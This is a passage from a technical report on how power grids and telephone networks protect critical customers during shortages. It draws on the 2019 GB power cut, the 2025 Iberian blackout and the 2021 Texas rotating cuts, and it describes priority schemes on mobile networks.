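| About 1 second | Hornsea lost 737 MW, Little Barford's steam turbine 244 MW and small local generators about 150 MW |
| Shortly afterwards | The rapid fall in frequency tripped another 350–430 MW of small generators |
| 25 seconds | Reserves stopped the fall at 49.1 Hz |
| 58 seconds | A gas turbine at Little Barford tripped, losing 210 MW |
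| Before 76 seconds | About 200 MW more of small generators tripped as frequency reached 49 Hz |
| 76 seconds | Frequency passed 48.8 Hz and the first-stage relays cut off customers |
| 85 seconds | Staff shut down Little Barford's other gas turbine, losing 187 MW |
| Under 5 minutes | Frequency returned to 50 Hz |
| 13 minutes | The control room told network operators to start reconnecting customers |
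| About 45 minutes | The last customers got their power back |

National Grid ESO held reserves to cover a loss of 1,000 MW, the largest single loss it expected. By the time the relays operated, the grid had lost at least 1,990 MW. Reserve providers due to respond within ten seconds delivered 17% less than they should have, although Ofgem did not think full delivery would have prevented the power cut.

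After the first stage cut demand, frequency rose back above 48.8 Hz within 200 milliseconds, and none of the later stages had to operate in England and Wales. But network operators disconnected only about 4% of demand on average, and some disconnected much less. Ofgem attributed this mainly to the permitted error in the relays, some of which did not operate because frequency dipped below 48.8 Hz so briefly.

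In southern Scotland, by contrast, some of SP Distribution's relays disconnected customers who should have kept their power. The relays should not have operated until frequency fell to 48.5 Hz, but an incorrect setting made them open at 48.8 Hz. About 23,000 customers lost power, which reduced demand by 22 MW. The extra reduction did not harm the grid. Examining the feeders would not have revealed the error beforehand, so a utility has to test each relay's setting as well as check which feeder it controls.

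After an automatic cut, network operators must wait for the control room's permission before they reconnect anyone. UK Power Networks had reconnected all of the roughly 79,000 affected customers in its eastern region by 16:56, ten minutes before permission came and about a minute before frequency reached 50 Hz. It had also reconnected some customers in the south-east early. Ofgem traced the early reconnections to how the company had configured its operational systems, and warned that reconnecting early could have jeopardised the recovery. The two regional companies agreed to pay £1.5 million between them. Anyone automating restoration needs a way to block it after a low-frequency cut, because reconnection that helps customers after an ordinary fault could make a national shortage worse.

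### Why the cut saved so little power

Small generators connected to local networks accounted for between 1,300 and 1,500 MW of the generation lost on 9 August, possibly more than the two large power stations. Many tripped because of their own protection equipment, which shuts a generator down when voltage shifts suddenly or frequency changes too fast. Engineers fit this equipment because a generator that keeps running after its local network has separated from the main grid can endanger people working on the lines.

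Some older generators were set to disconnect if frequency fell faster than 0.125 Hz per second. In the worked example above, any loss greater than 600 MW would make it fall faster than that. The settings protected each local network, but they also meant that hundreds of small generators could shut down together just when the grid needed them. Other generators tripped at 49 Hz, perhaps because their owners had never made a settings change required by the local network rules.

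The relays themselves may then have disconnected many more embedded generators. Local networks cut 892 MW of demand, but the national grid gained only about 350 MW of relief, little more than 1% of the roughly 29 GW of transmission demand reported in *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system frequency incident* (MacIver, Bell and Nedd, 2021). The other 550 MW or so of expected relief was lost because embedded generation stopped at about the same time.

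E3C thought that relays had most likely cut off these generators along with their feeders. That may be only part of the explanation, because Ofgem describes the 892 MW as net demand, which should already allow for generation on the disconnected feeders. Some of the missing generators were therefore probably shut down by their own controls while their feeders stayed connected. Most network operators recorded generation only every half hour, so investigators could not settle the question.

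If customers on a feeder use 10 MW and solar panels on the same feeder produce 6 MW, disconnecting it reduces demand on the grid by only 4 MW. If the panels produce 12 MW, the feeder is exporting 2 MW, so disconnecting it makes the shortage 2 MW worse and leaves everyone on it without power. National Grid ESO listed 110,273 disconnected customers in south-west England but counted no reduction in demand for them. The figure may have been missing, or local generation may have been covering most of their demand.

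Relays also disconnected some businesses that National Grid ESO was paying to provide reserves. Engineers who choose which feeders the relays disconnect need to know what is generating on them as well as who is using power. The best choice on a winter evening may be a poor one on a sunny afternoon, when solar panels on the feeder are generating.

### Sites cut off by relays and by their own equipment

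Relays disconnected only two of the four hospitals that lost mains supply on 9 August. The other two lost supply when their own safety systems reacted to the disturbance. Many of the day's other disruptions also began in customers' equipment.

| Service | Disconnected by relays | Affected by their own equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Two | Two |
| Airports | Newcastle | One, which switched to backup power and then had a fault on its internal network |
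| Water treatment works | One | One |
| Railways | Power for trains on the Wirral line, three London stations and two signalling sites | 29 trains that shut down |
| Industry | None reported | An oil refinery and a chemicals plant |

One of the two hospitals that disconnected themselves was evidently Ipswich, where demand halved within 14 seconds. UK Power Networks confirmed that the hospital was not on a relay feeder and that no relay had affected the substations supplying it, so moving it to a more protected feeder would have made no difference. All four hospitals switched to backup power automatically.

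The trains caused the greatest disruption, even though the overhead lines stayed live. A software setting shut down two types of Thameslink train when frequency fell below 49 Hz. Their manufacturer had apparently read the industry standard as permitting this, although it set a lower operating limit of 47 Hz. Drivers could restart some of the 29 stranded trains, but 22 were locked out and needed a technician. Train companies cancelled 371 services, and disruption continued into the weekend, although the power cut lasted 45 minutes at most.

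Newcastle Airport lost its mains supply for 18 minutes, although its backup worked. Three days later it applied to become a protected site under ESEC, and its network operator registered it. Registration gave the airport more protection in a rota cut, but the network operator would have to move its feeder out of the relay scheme separately.

E3C explains that the Grid Code does not require the automatic disconnection scheme to protect hospitals or any other essential service, because the scheme exists to stabilise the grid. Network operators have some discretion over which feeders to include, although the layout of the network limits it. Ofgem found that operators used this discretion very differently, and that some gave much more thought than others to the sites they might cut off.

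People who use medical equipment at home had no protection or warning either. If they were as common among the affected customers as among UK Power Networks' customers, about 16,000 of the connections cut off served such a person. Most ventilator batteries would last through a cut of this length, but a bedside oxygen concentrator without a battery would have stopped immediately.

### Automatic shedding in the Iberian blackout

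Automatic shedding in Spain and Portugal worked largely as designed on 28 April 2025, but the grid still collapsed. The European expert panel's final report attributes the blackout to a rapid rise in voltage, which frequency relays cannot correct.

Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded power lines produce it and raise the voltage. Many Spanish renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. When their output fell, they absorbed less, and voltage rose. The high voltage then tripped other generators, so even less reactive power was absorbed.

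Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the panel's report, describes how quickly Spain lost generation. Voltage began to rise at many points from 12:32. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW was lost near Badajoz 19 seconds later, followed by 928 MW across several regions. In all, Spain lost more than 2.5 GW in about 78 seconds.

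By 12:33:19, generators in Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of Europe and frequency was dropping. Automatic shedding began, but the alternating-current lines to France disconnected two seconds later, and the last link disconnected at 12:33:24. According to an extract from the panel's report, reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the defence systems cut off pumps and local distribution load in Spain, and Portugal also lost industrial customers.

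ENTSO-E's expert panel found that the shedding schemes met the applicable requirements. The slides from its press briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), state that the schemes could not stop the blackout because of its "overvoltage nature". It is less certain what happened on individual feeders. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), reported that shedding on the transmission grid had worked correctly, but said it lacked enough information to assess the cuts on local networks.

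Load shedding probably made the voltage problem somewhat worse. Disconnecting customers lightens the load on power lines and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power, both of which raise the voltage. Spain's government inquiry concluded that load shedding may have contributed to the surge, according to Enlit, and Bialek agrees. The panel's diagram of causes also includes a further loss of reactive power absorption by load and generators, but it does not show how much of that loss was due to the relays. The relays cannot have started the cascade, because it was well under way before they acted.

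More inertia would not have prevented the collapse either. A larger *H* in the formula slows the fall in frequency and gives load shedding more time to work, but in the panel's simulations Iberia lost synchronism with the rest of the European grid even with much more inertia.

The panel recommended modernising shedding schemes to account for embedded generation. One option is reverse-power blocking, which stops a relay from opening a feeder that is exporting power. This looks like a better check than searching a list of hospitals, because substation equipment can measure the direction of flow directly. But on a sunny day it could block many relays at once, so operators would need enough other feeders in the scheme to make up the difference. The panel also wanted defence plans to respond to rapid changes in voltage, and operators to see power flows on individual feeders in real time.

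### The overlap with rotating cuts

If a feeder is already off for a rotating cut, a relay cannot disconnect it again. Bluebonnet in Texas avoids this by keeping its relay feeders out of the rotation. In Britain, feeders used for short-notice cuts have historically been separate from relay feeders too. But the 18 load blocks used in ESEC and the new rotation protocol are not separated this way. Ofgem acknowledged this when it approved the protocol in July 2026, and left the problem to a later project.

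The two schemes cannot be completely separated at the present percentages, because the load blocks contain 90% of demand and relays in England and Wales cover up to 60%. At least 50% of demand would be in both schemes even if every protected feeder had a relay, and the overlap would rise to 60% if none did. Keeping relay feeders and protected feeders out of the rotation would leave only 30% of demand, or six blocks, to rotate.

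The danger depends on how evenly operators have spread the relays. Suppose the relays are spread evenly across all 18 load blocks, and four blocks, representing 20% of demand, are off. The first stage would then cut 3.9% of normal demand instead of 5%, and all nine stages together would cut 47% instead of 60%. Since total demand would also be lower, each stage would still remove nearly the planned share of what was left. But a power station failure would remove just as much supply as before, so the grid might need more stages to make up for it.

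An uneven spread is more dangerous. If most of the first-stage feeders in a region were in blocks A to D, that stage would disconnect very little load there while those blocks were off. The level of automatic protection could change every three hours without control room staff knowing. Before every change of blocks, scheduling software could calculate how much load remained behind each relay stage and warn staff if it was too low.

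Ofgem's main reassurance was that the protocol keeps four fast load blocks in reserve. NESO can order these to be disconnected before frequency falls far enough to trigger the relays, which makes it less likely that both schemes will operate together. This helps when a shortage develops over several minutes, but it would do little in a sudden failure like the one in 2019, when the first disconnections came 18 seconds after the last major loss.

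A rotation schedule could also reconnect customers too early. If a relay opens a feeder in block C shortly before that block's turn in the rotation ends, the schedule could switch the feeder back on while frequency is still low. To prevent this, the software would have to record why each breaker is open and wait until every reason has cleared before closing it.

### Whether relays should spare protected feeders

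Operators have enough unprotected demand to avoid disconnecting most protected sites. The first stage disconnects only 5% of demand, and about 90% of demand is unprotected. Even all nine stages together would disconnect only two thirds of the unprotected demand in England and Wales. An operator would need a good reason to put a major hospital in the first stage, such as having few other feeders to choose from in that part of the network.

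In practice, operators have a narrower choice because they have to spread the cuts evenly across the network, as far as is practicable, and should avoid feeders with a lot of embedded generation. The relays also do not operate at the level of individual sites, so Ofgem concluded that isolating particular sites was generally unfeasible. It still expected operators to consider how to keep critical sites out of the early stages. National Grid ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) similarly recommended reviewing which facilities were in the scheme.

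The case against going further is that these cuts are rare and usually short, while failing to make them could black out the whole country. E3C counted only one other comparable loss of generation in the previous 25 years, in May 2008. Both hospitals that the relays cut off in 2019 had working backup. If operators had exempted so many feeders that the first stage failed to stop the fall in frequency, later stages would have cut off many more people. After a total collapse like the one in Iberia, even a protected hospital would have to rely on its generator, and for much longer.

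Operators should therefore assign relays so that protected feeders stay connected, as long as every stage still cuts enough demand. Protected sites that cannot be spared this way should go in the last stages, which operate only when the grid is close to collapse. Operators would need to review the assignments whenever a hospital moved, a solar farm connected or engineers changed the network layout. Software can help plan the assignments in advance, but relays should not have to wait for its output when frequency falls.

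## The Texas power cuts of February 2021 and the rules changed after them

In February 2021, grid operators in Texas and neighbouring states ordered the largest controlled load shedding in US history. The Texas protection rules failed in two ways. Most of the gas sites that investigators later surveyed were not on network companies' lists of critical customers, so some cuts reduced the fuel supply to power stations. Once companies had set aside their critical feeders and those reserved for under-frequency relays, some also had too few left to rotate the cuts between them. In Austin, many homes had no power for days while the city centre stayed lit.

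### The night of 15 February

Texas was more exposed than its neighbours because ERCOT's grid is largely separate from the rest of the country and could import little more than 1,000 MW. Demand reached a winter record of 69,871 MW on the evening of Sunday 14 February. Around 10 pm, power stations began to fail in the cold much faster than before, and the grid lost about 6,000 MW of generation in three hours. The times below come from *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the joint inquiry report by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid. Normal grid frequency in the United States is 60 Hz.

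| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 February, 00:15 | ERCOT declared an emergency and called on customers who had agreed to reduce demand |
| 01:20 | ERCOT ordered the first 1,000 MW of cuts |
| 01:45 | It ordered another 1,000 MW |
| 01:50 | It ordered another 3,000 MW |
| 01:51 | Frequency fell below 59.4 Hz |
| 01:54 | Frequency reached its lowest point, 59.304 Hz |
| 01:55 | ERCOT ordered another 3,500 MW, and frequency rose above 59.4 Hz |
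| 02:00 | It ordered another 2,000 MW, for a total of 10,500 MW |
| 02:02 | Frequency passed 60 Hz |
| 19:00 | Cuts peaked at 20,000 MW |
| 17 February, 23:55 | ERCOT told network companies to restore all remaining load |

Frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for four minutes and 23 seconds. At that level, protective relays on about 17,000 MW of generation start a nine-minute timer. If the timer had run out, those generators would have shut down, which could have blacked out the whole ERCOT grid.

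The relays that disconnect customers helped little because their first stage starts at 59.3 Hz, just below the lowest frequency that night. About 276 MW of load tripped near that threshold, but the rest stayed connected while the generators' timers ran. The whole relay scheme covered about 25% of load, or roughly 15,000 MW at the time, so even if all of it had tripped, it might not have made up for the loss of 17,000 MW of generation.

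Control room staff therefore had to save the grid by ordering cuts. They had time because frequency fell slowly, by about 0.3 Hz in the five minutes to 01:49. But the first two orders were too small, together totalling only slightly more than the 1,712 MW of generation that failed in those five minutes. Frequency recovered only after ERCOT moved to steps of 3,000 MW or more. Software that sheds load in small steps, to spare as many customers as possible, could also cut too little unless it allows for how fast supply is falling.

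More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, from causes that included hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and medical conditions made worse by the cold. FERC and NERC link most of the deaths to the power outages. The count does not separate people who lost power on ERCOT's orders from those whose lines broke under ice, so it does not show how many lives a better protection rule would have saved.

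### Gas sites missing from the lists

Gas wells, and the plants that clean the gas before it enters a pipeline, often run on electricity from the local network. Texas network companies had designed their load-shedding plans to spare critical customers such as hospitals and police stations. Most of the gas production and processing sites in the inquiry's survey were not listed as critical and had no other protection from ordered cuts. ERCOT did not anticipate the problem, partly because it only orders the cuts and the network companies choose which feeders to cut.

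Other places had already dealt with this risk on paper. California exempted the fuel supplies that keep its power system running in 2001, and Britain now puts gas terminals and compressor stations in Tier 0. Without that protection, load shedding can feed on itself:

```
Power stations produce too little
        ↓
Network companies cut feeders
        ↓
Gas wells and processing plants lose power
        ↓
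Less gas reaches power stations
        ↓
Power stations produce even less (back to the top)
```

A little algebra shows when the loop becomes dangerous. Suppose the original shortage is *D* megawatts, and every megawatt of cuts eventually causes the loss of *g* megawatts of generation. The total cut *C* then has to cover both the original shortage and the generation that the cuts themselves remove:

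C = D + g·C, so C = D / (1 − g)

With a shortage of 10,000 MW, operators would have to cut about 11,100 MW if *g* were 0.1 and 20,000 MW if it were 0.5. If *g* reached 1, no amount of cutting would close the gap. Nobody knows the value of *g* in Texas that week. Many gas sites were not on any list, and ice was bringing down power lines during the same days, so investigators could not tell how many sites had lost power because of ordered cuts.

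The loop between power cuts and gas shortages did not start the crisis, because gas production began to fall around 7 February, more than a week before the first ordered cut. Wells froze, and some companies shut theirs to protect the equipment. By 17 February, output in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana was less than half its January average. According to FERC and NERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations*, a presentation of the inquiry's preliminary findings, 60% of the gas-fired generating units that had fuel problems had already failed or reduced output by 14 February.

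The other 40% presumably had their first fuel problems after the cuts began, but the loop did not necessarily cause them, because the weather was also much colder by then. The cuts could also have prolonged shortages at units that were already short of gas, so the loop may have affected more than the 40%.

Over the whole event, in Texas and the neighbouring regions, gas supply problems caused about 27% of generator failures and reductions in output, while freezing equipment caused 44%. In 81% of the freezing cases, the temperature was above the minimum the owner had said the unit could handle. A perfect list of gas sites would have removed one cause of the shortage, but Texas would still have needed very large cuts.

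Two operators outside ERCOT, in the Southwest Power Pool grid region to the north, avoided the loop by phoning gas firms during the storm. They either left gas sites connected or checked that the sites had their own generators before cutting them off. Pipeline companies mostly had backup power too, and outages had little effect on them. The sites most in need of protection were therefore the wells and processing plants further upstream.

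### Austin's automated schedule runs out of feeders

Austin Energy had prepared for rotating cuts by revising its load-shedding list after a winter storm in 2011, ranking its critical loads in two categories, and installing software to run the rotation. The American Public Power Association reports that the utility expected the software to give each non-critical feeder 15 minutes of power followed by 10 minutes without.

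On that schedule each feeder is off 40% of the time, so the cut can be no larger than 40% of the rotation pool. In 2011, ERCOT told Austin Energy to cut 158 MW for six hours. A pool of about 400 MW would have been enough for that. In 2021, ERCOT ordered cuts of more than 700 MW, and they lasted three days, according to the Austin Monitor. Rotating cuts of that size on the 15-and-10 schedule would have required a pool of at least 1,750 MW.

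Austin Energy could not negotiate its share of the cuts. ERCOT divides each cut among network companies according to their peak load in the previous year. Oncor, which serves the Dallas area, had to provide 36% of the total, or about 7,200 MW when the cuts were largest. This formula is simple to calculate in an emergency, but it doesn't account for how much load each company can rotate. A city where hospitals and water works are spread over many feeders must cut the same percentage of its peak load as one where they share a few.

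New orders from ERCOT reached Austin Energy as often as every 30 minutes, and the software soon ran out of feeders on its list. Staff then manually disconnected feeders reserved for the under-frequency relays. At one point, ERCOT's orders had left 220,000 customers without power. The general manager, Jackie Sargent, said afterwards that rotating the outages would have endangered critical loads such as hospitals. The day after the cuts began, she had warned that even circuits serving those loads might have to be cut as "an absolute last resort" (McGlinchy, 2021, *Power could get cut to circuits that include hospitals*).

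Austin Energy in effect gave up its goals in order, starting with equal sharing of the outages, then part of its relay reserve, and leaving hospital circuits until last. That order is defensible, but the American Public Power Association describes staff making real-time decisions beyond anything they had contemplated. In control terms, the scheduling problem had become infeasible, and the software had no further step to take. An engineer setting up such a system should write down which requirement to drop first and who has to approve it.

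Staff at companies across ERCOT used relay feeders for ordered cuts, and each feeder used this way weakened the grid's last automatic defence. According to FERC and NERC figures, ordered cuts on 15 and 16 February ranged from 14% to 28% of peak load, while the relay scheme was supposed to hold another 25% in reserve. To rotate a 28% cut so that each customer in the rotation had power half the time, a company would have needed a pool of feeders carrying 56% of its load. With another 25% reserved for relays, only 19% would have been left for all its critical feeders and their associated load.

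Lincoln Electric System in Nebraska managed a smaller cut with much simpler equipment. It rotated the outages mostly by hand, affecting about 47,000 customers, and staff shortened each outage from two hours to one because of the severe cold. But its regional operator needed cuts for little more than four hours in total over two days, and at most 2,718 MW across the region. Austin's trouble came from the small size of its pool, which faster software would not have increased.

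### Why some neighbourhoods stayed on

The contrast between central and East Austin caused particular anger. Downtown gets its power from an interconnected network, so Austin Energy could not easily switch off one office block and leave the next one on. The utility said the network served a major hospital, warming centres, a COVID-19 care site and the state Capitol, according to The Austin Independent. Staff would also have had to enter underground vaults to switch off some of the circuits. Sargent considered this too dangerous in the ice, KUT reported in *Austin Energy Says It's Looking At Ways To Make The Next Blackout* (2021). The utility could only ask downtown businesses to turn off what they did not need.

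East Austin is historically Black and Hispanic, and many residents suspected unfair treatment. E&E News' *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts* describes a man in a mostly Latino neighbourhood who spent four days without power within sight of the lit towers downtown. Officials replied that wealthier districts had lost power too, according to the City of Austin's *Winter Storm Uri After-Action Report & Improvement Plan Technical Report* (2021). Both accounts can be true, since the exemption for downtown had a technical reason but still left neighbouring districts to carry more of the cut.

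Exempting a circuit from cuts did not guarantee it would keep power. The City of Austin's review found that power flickered off at fire stations, police stations and shelters, and that staff had to move people out of shelters that lost power. The review does not separate ordered cuts from ice damage, but the shelters needed generators in either case.

The utility's list of medically vulnerable customers was also very short. Austin Energy (2022) says it contacted 365 customers associated with its registry during the storm, and sent staff to the homes of those it could not reach. That is fewer than one in a thousand of its more than 400,000 residential customers, compared with about one in 70 connections at UK Power Networks. Most people in Austin who relied on medical equipment were probably missing from the registry, as in the New Orleans pilot of 2013.

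### Feeders that were slow to come back

The ordered cuts ended late on 17 February, but many feeders could not be switched straight back on. According to the utility's briefing in the City of Austin's *Special Called Joint Meeting of the Electric Utility and Resource Management Commissions* (2021), falling trees and branches had damaged feeders while they were off, and homes that had gone days without heating would draw so much power at once that crews had to divide the feeders and reconnect them one section at a time. Ice had jammed some of the switches they needed.

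Long outages created more repair work than short ones would have. When a feeder stays off for three days, the utility cannot easily notice that a branch has brought down a line, but it finds such damage quickly if power returns to the feeder every hour. Restoration software should treat a feeder that has been off for days as possibly damaged and too heavily loaded to reconnect in one step.

Austin Energy also had to cut off more homes than ERCOT's orders required, because it could only switch whole circuits. If ERCOT orders a 1 MW cut and the smallest available circuit carries 1.5 MW, about 100 extra homes lose power, based on figures in KUT's *Austin Energy says it's trying to better target who gets power* (2021). The excess is small in a 700 MW cut, because a utility can combine circuits to come close to the target. The greater benefit of smaller circuits is that they can separate a hospital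 from its neighbours, so that the neighbours can be included in rotating outages.

### Enlarging the rotation pool

In its after-action report, Austin Energy listed 19 observations and 112 improvements, including changes to its circuits and a plan for reducing demand downtown. It also advised critical customers to secure their own backup power. The City of Austin later reported that the utility was increasing the load it could cut manually, to improve its chances of rotating outages in another severe shortage. KVUE reported that by early 2022 the utility had altered some circuits so that it could keep critical sites on while cutting off homes.

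Like Bluebonnet, San Antonio's utility, CPS Energy, rotated outages only among circuits outside its relay and critical groups, according to Texas Public Radio (2021). After the storm it added 100 to 150 circuits to the rotation, aiming for 15-minute outages and hoping to follow them with hours of power. But a manager warned in KSAT's *CPS Energy aims for 15 minute rolling blackouts* (2021) that during the worst of another shortage as bad as February's, customers might get power for only 15 minutes at a time.

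If CPS Energy moved the extra circuits out of the critical group, some sites or their neighbours lost their exemption. If it took them from the relay group, it had to find other feeders for the relays. Dividing existing feeders avoids this choice, but it costs money and takes time. When asked, Austin Energy's deputy general manager could not say definitely whether its new circuits had left the city better prepared.

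### The new Texas laws and the federal standard

Texas passed two laws in 2021 on designating gas facilities as critical. Senate Bill 3, the broader of the two, took effect on 8 June. It required the state's utility commission and the Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas, to write rules together for designating critical gas sites. These could include wells, processing plants, pipelines and the water disposal sites that gas production depends on. House Bill 3648 also required the two agencies to set up a process for designating gas facilities as critical in an energy emergency.

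Senate Bill 3 also created a committee to map the state's electricity supply chain and update the map every year. The map matters as much as the list, because a network company's own records don't show which well supplies which power station. The law also required better communication between the gas and electricity industries, and cold-weather preparations at power stations and the gas sites that directly serve them. Given the inquiry's evidence on freezing, these preparations probably do more to prevent large cuts than any change to the lists.

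The law allows only gas sites that are prepared to operate in severe weather to be designated as critical. This avoids removing feeders from the rotation pool to protect wells that will freeze anyway. But if an unprepared plant keeps running and a power station depends on it, the network company could cut off the plant while following its list correctly. Operators need a way to add such plants to the list during an emergency.

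The federal regulator, FERC, approved a new version of the emergency operations standard, EOP-011-4, in 2024. The version in force during the storm, EOP-011-1, already required operators to minimise the overlap between ordered cuts and relay feeders. Operators still cut relay feeders, because "minimise" allows overlap when there is nothing else left to cut.

EOP-011-4 keeps that flexible wording but covers more of the problem. Load-shedding plans must:

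- minimise the overlap between circuits used for ordered cuts and those reserved for automatic relays
- limit the use of relay circuits for ordered cuts to situations where system conditions warrant it
- minimise the overlap between circuits chosen for shedding and those that serve loads critical to the grid
- identify critical gas loads that the grid depends on, and give them priority.

Companies have 30 months to comply with the standard's new load-shedding duties, which gives them time to trace gas sites to feeders and rearrange their relays. Until then, a utility may still be using a plan that predates these requirements, so anyone who connects a controller to that plan should check each of the four points directly.

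None of these duties is a hard constraint. A strict ban on using relay feeders would have forced Austin Energy to either disobey ERCOT or disconnect hospitals. The phrase "where warranted by system conditions" leaves room for judgement, but a controller needs a more exact rule. A designer could set a minimum load that must stay behind each relay stage and require a named person to approve going below it.

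### A severe storm without ordered cuts

The Texas grid's hardest test in the winter of 2025–26 came in January. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) reports no energy emergency, no appeal to save power and no systemwide outages, so the storm did not test the lists. Ice caused local outages where it brought down lines or trees. In Austin, these peaked at about 4,000 customers, compared with 220,000 in 2021, according to Reporting Texas (2026).

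This is some evidence that the wider reforms helped. ERCOT points to compulsory weatherisation, larger reserves and greater use of batteries, and it planned at least 450 inspections that winter. But demand was also lower than forecast, because cloud kept parts of the state warmer and many schools and businesses closed. The two storms differed too much for the fall in Austin's outages to measure the effect of the reforms.

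It is even weaker evidence about protected customers, because ERCOT ordered no cuts. No one found out whether a gas plant was missing from a list, or whether Austin could now rotate a 700 MW cut. Utilities could learn more by replaying the orders of February 2021 against their current feeders in an exercise, to work out how long each block would be off, how much load would remain behind the relays, and which gas sites would lose power.

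### When the list gets too long

Adding gas sites to the critical list leaves fewer feeders to rotate outages among, which worsens the problem Austin had unless utilities also divide their feeders. Rural companies face the greatest risk because they may have wells on a large share of their feeders.

San Antonio's review illustrates the conflict. According to CPS Energy's summary, it recommended that the utility reconsider how many circuits it classed as critical and how it classified them, and that it look for ways to supply water pumping stations in critical areas. Both recommendations are reasonable, but the second could easily return circuits to the critical list that the first had removed.

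Because of the feedback loop, gas sites could be compared by how much power cutting their feeders would really save. This is the load on the feeder minus the generation that the cut would put out of action. For example, suppose two feeders each carry 6 MW. One serves a processing plant that keeps 90 MW of generation running, so cutting it would make the shortage 84 MW worse, and it should stay on. The other serves a few wells that together support 1 MW of generation, so cutting it would still save 5 MW, and it can take its turn in the rotation.

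This calculation is hard in practice because gas from many wells mixes in the same pipeline, and gas already in the pipe can keep a power station running for a while after a well stops. A well that loses power in freezing weather may also take much longer to restart than the feeder takes to reconnect, so even a short rotating cut could cause a long loss of gas. Gas companies would have to supply estimates of these effects before winter and update them as conditions changed. Where they cannot, a working generator at the gas site is safer, because it protects the fuel supply and lets the feeder's other customers share the cuts.

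## Priority on telephone and mobile networks

A mobile network can refuse one customer while still serving the person next door, which Austin Energy could not do. Each phone identifies itself through its SIM card, so an operator can protect a paramedic without also protecting the rest of the street as associated load. This works only if the network has the right information about the paramedic's account and the nearest mast has power.

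### How a crowded mast handles a call

Suppose a stadium roof collapses and thousands of people nearby start using their phones while a fire commander is trying to call the control room through the same mast.

The first filter, **access class barring**, works before a phone requests a connection. This is necessary because requests also use capacity, and if thousands of phones keep sending them, the mast may never receive the commander's. Every ordinary SIM has an access class from 0 to 9, assigned more or less at random. Some SIMs also have a special class, such as 12 for security services, 13 for utilities or 14 for emergency services. On older networks, the operator can bar the ordinary classes in turn, some at a time, much like load blocks in a rota.

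A 4G mast can instead broadcast a probability. If the probability is 0.2, each ordinary phone picks a random number between 0 and 1 and requests a connection only if it is below 0.2. About 200 in every thousand phones then send a request. The others wait before trying again. If the mast has set a nominal wait of 16 seconds, each phone waits between 11 and 21 seconds. The special classes and emergency calls have separate settings, so the operator can let them through while holding back everyone else. 5G works in a similar way.

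If the commander's request gets through but every channel is busy, the network may put the call in a **queue** for the next free channel. If a mast is carrying 60 calls that last two minutes on average, one ends about every two seconds, so the commander gets a channel almost at once and nobody is cut off. Queuing helps less when long video or data sessions fill the mast.

The network ranks connections by their **allocation and retention priority**, which has three parts: a level from 1 (highest) to 15, a flag that allows the connection to displace others, and a flag that allows others to displace it. These settings normally come from the customer's account record in the operator's database. An operator might use values like these:

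| Connection | Level | Can displace others | Others can displace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency call | 1 | Yes | No |
| Fire commander | 3 | Yes | No |
| Hospital manager | 6 | No | No |
| Ordinary call | 10 | No | Yes |
| Ordinary video stream | 12 | No | Yes |

**Pre-emption** means dropping or reducing one connection to make room for another. With these values, the mast would drop the video stream to admit the commander, then ordinary calls if it needed more room. It would leave the hospital manager connected, even though the commander ranks higher, because the manager's last flag is "No".

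This is a strict priority order among connections that others can displace. But a second commander at level 3 cannot displace the first, so if emergency workers take up all of the mast's capacity, no allocation can serve them all, and the next worker's connection has to wait or fail. A long list of protected phones therefore weakens protection here too, although each addition takes up only one user's capacity.

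Allocation and retention priority determines who gets and keeps a connection. Other settings determine whose data goes first on a busy mast and each account's maximum speed. A fire crew with the highest priority can still have a connection too slow to use if its account has a low speed limit.

### Who qualifies for priority

The American and British schemes record a user's right to priority in different places.

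| Scheme | Who qualifies | Where the right is recorded | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GETS (US) | Government, emergency services and critical industries, for staff with emergency roles | A PIN on a card | Priority for calls, mainly over landline networks |
| WPS (US) | Broadly the same groups | The mobile account | Priority for a mobile channel when the user dials *272 before the number |
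| TSP (US) | Organisations with circuits that matter to national security or emergencies | A code attached to each circuit | Earlier installation and repair |
| FirstNet (US) | Emergency services, with a second group that includes utilities and hospitals | The SIM and account | Priority at all times, with pre-emption for the emergency services |
| MTPAS (UK) | Organisations that respond to emergencies, through their local resilience forum | The SIM | Access when an operator bars ordinary phones |

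The Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS) works from a borrowed phone, because the user dials an access number and enters a PIN. The Wireless Priority Service (WPS) is tied to a mobile account, so an official whose battery dies cannot use it on a colleague's phone that lacks WPS. Originally, WPS calls waited for the next free channel and did not cut off other calls. Federal rules adopted in 2022 let carriers cut off or degrade other calls to make room for some priority calls, but never calls to 911.

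Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP), the repair scheme, applies only to circuits that an organisation has registered. A hospital that replaces a phone line therefore has to transfer its TSP code to the new line, or the new line will have no priority.

AT&T runs FirstNet under a contract with a federal authority. FirstNet has its own block of radio spectrum, which ordinary AT&T customers can use until emergency services need it. Managers can also raise a user's priority during an incident, for example to help a utility crew making a gas leak safe. This is useful because a user's importance can change during an emergency before their account record is updated.

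Under Britain's Mobile Telecommunication Privileged Access Scheme (MTPAS), the police commander in charge of a major incident notifies the mobile operators, which monitor congestion and decide whether to restrict ordinary phones. After the London bombings of July 2005, the City of London Police had one operator, O2, activate an earlier version of the scheme around Aldgate. The restriction lasted more than four hours and blocked hundreds of thousands of call attempts. Some ambulance managers also lost service because their phones did not have the special SIMs needed for priority access.

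A scheme that people have to activate prevents unnecessary restrictions on the public, but it can fail if nobody requests priority or a user forgets the prefix. FirstNet avoids this problem by giving emergency services priority automatically. Automatic priority is probably the better default for a small, well-checked group, since it doesn't affect other users until the mast is full.

The US government has generally reported that well over 90% of GETS and WPS calls connect during emergencies. However, a success rate based on a network's call records can leave out calls that never reached the equipment that records them. The 2025 Optus failure shows how many calls can be missed this way.

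### When the mast loses power

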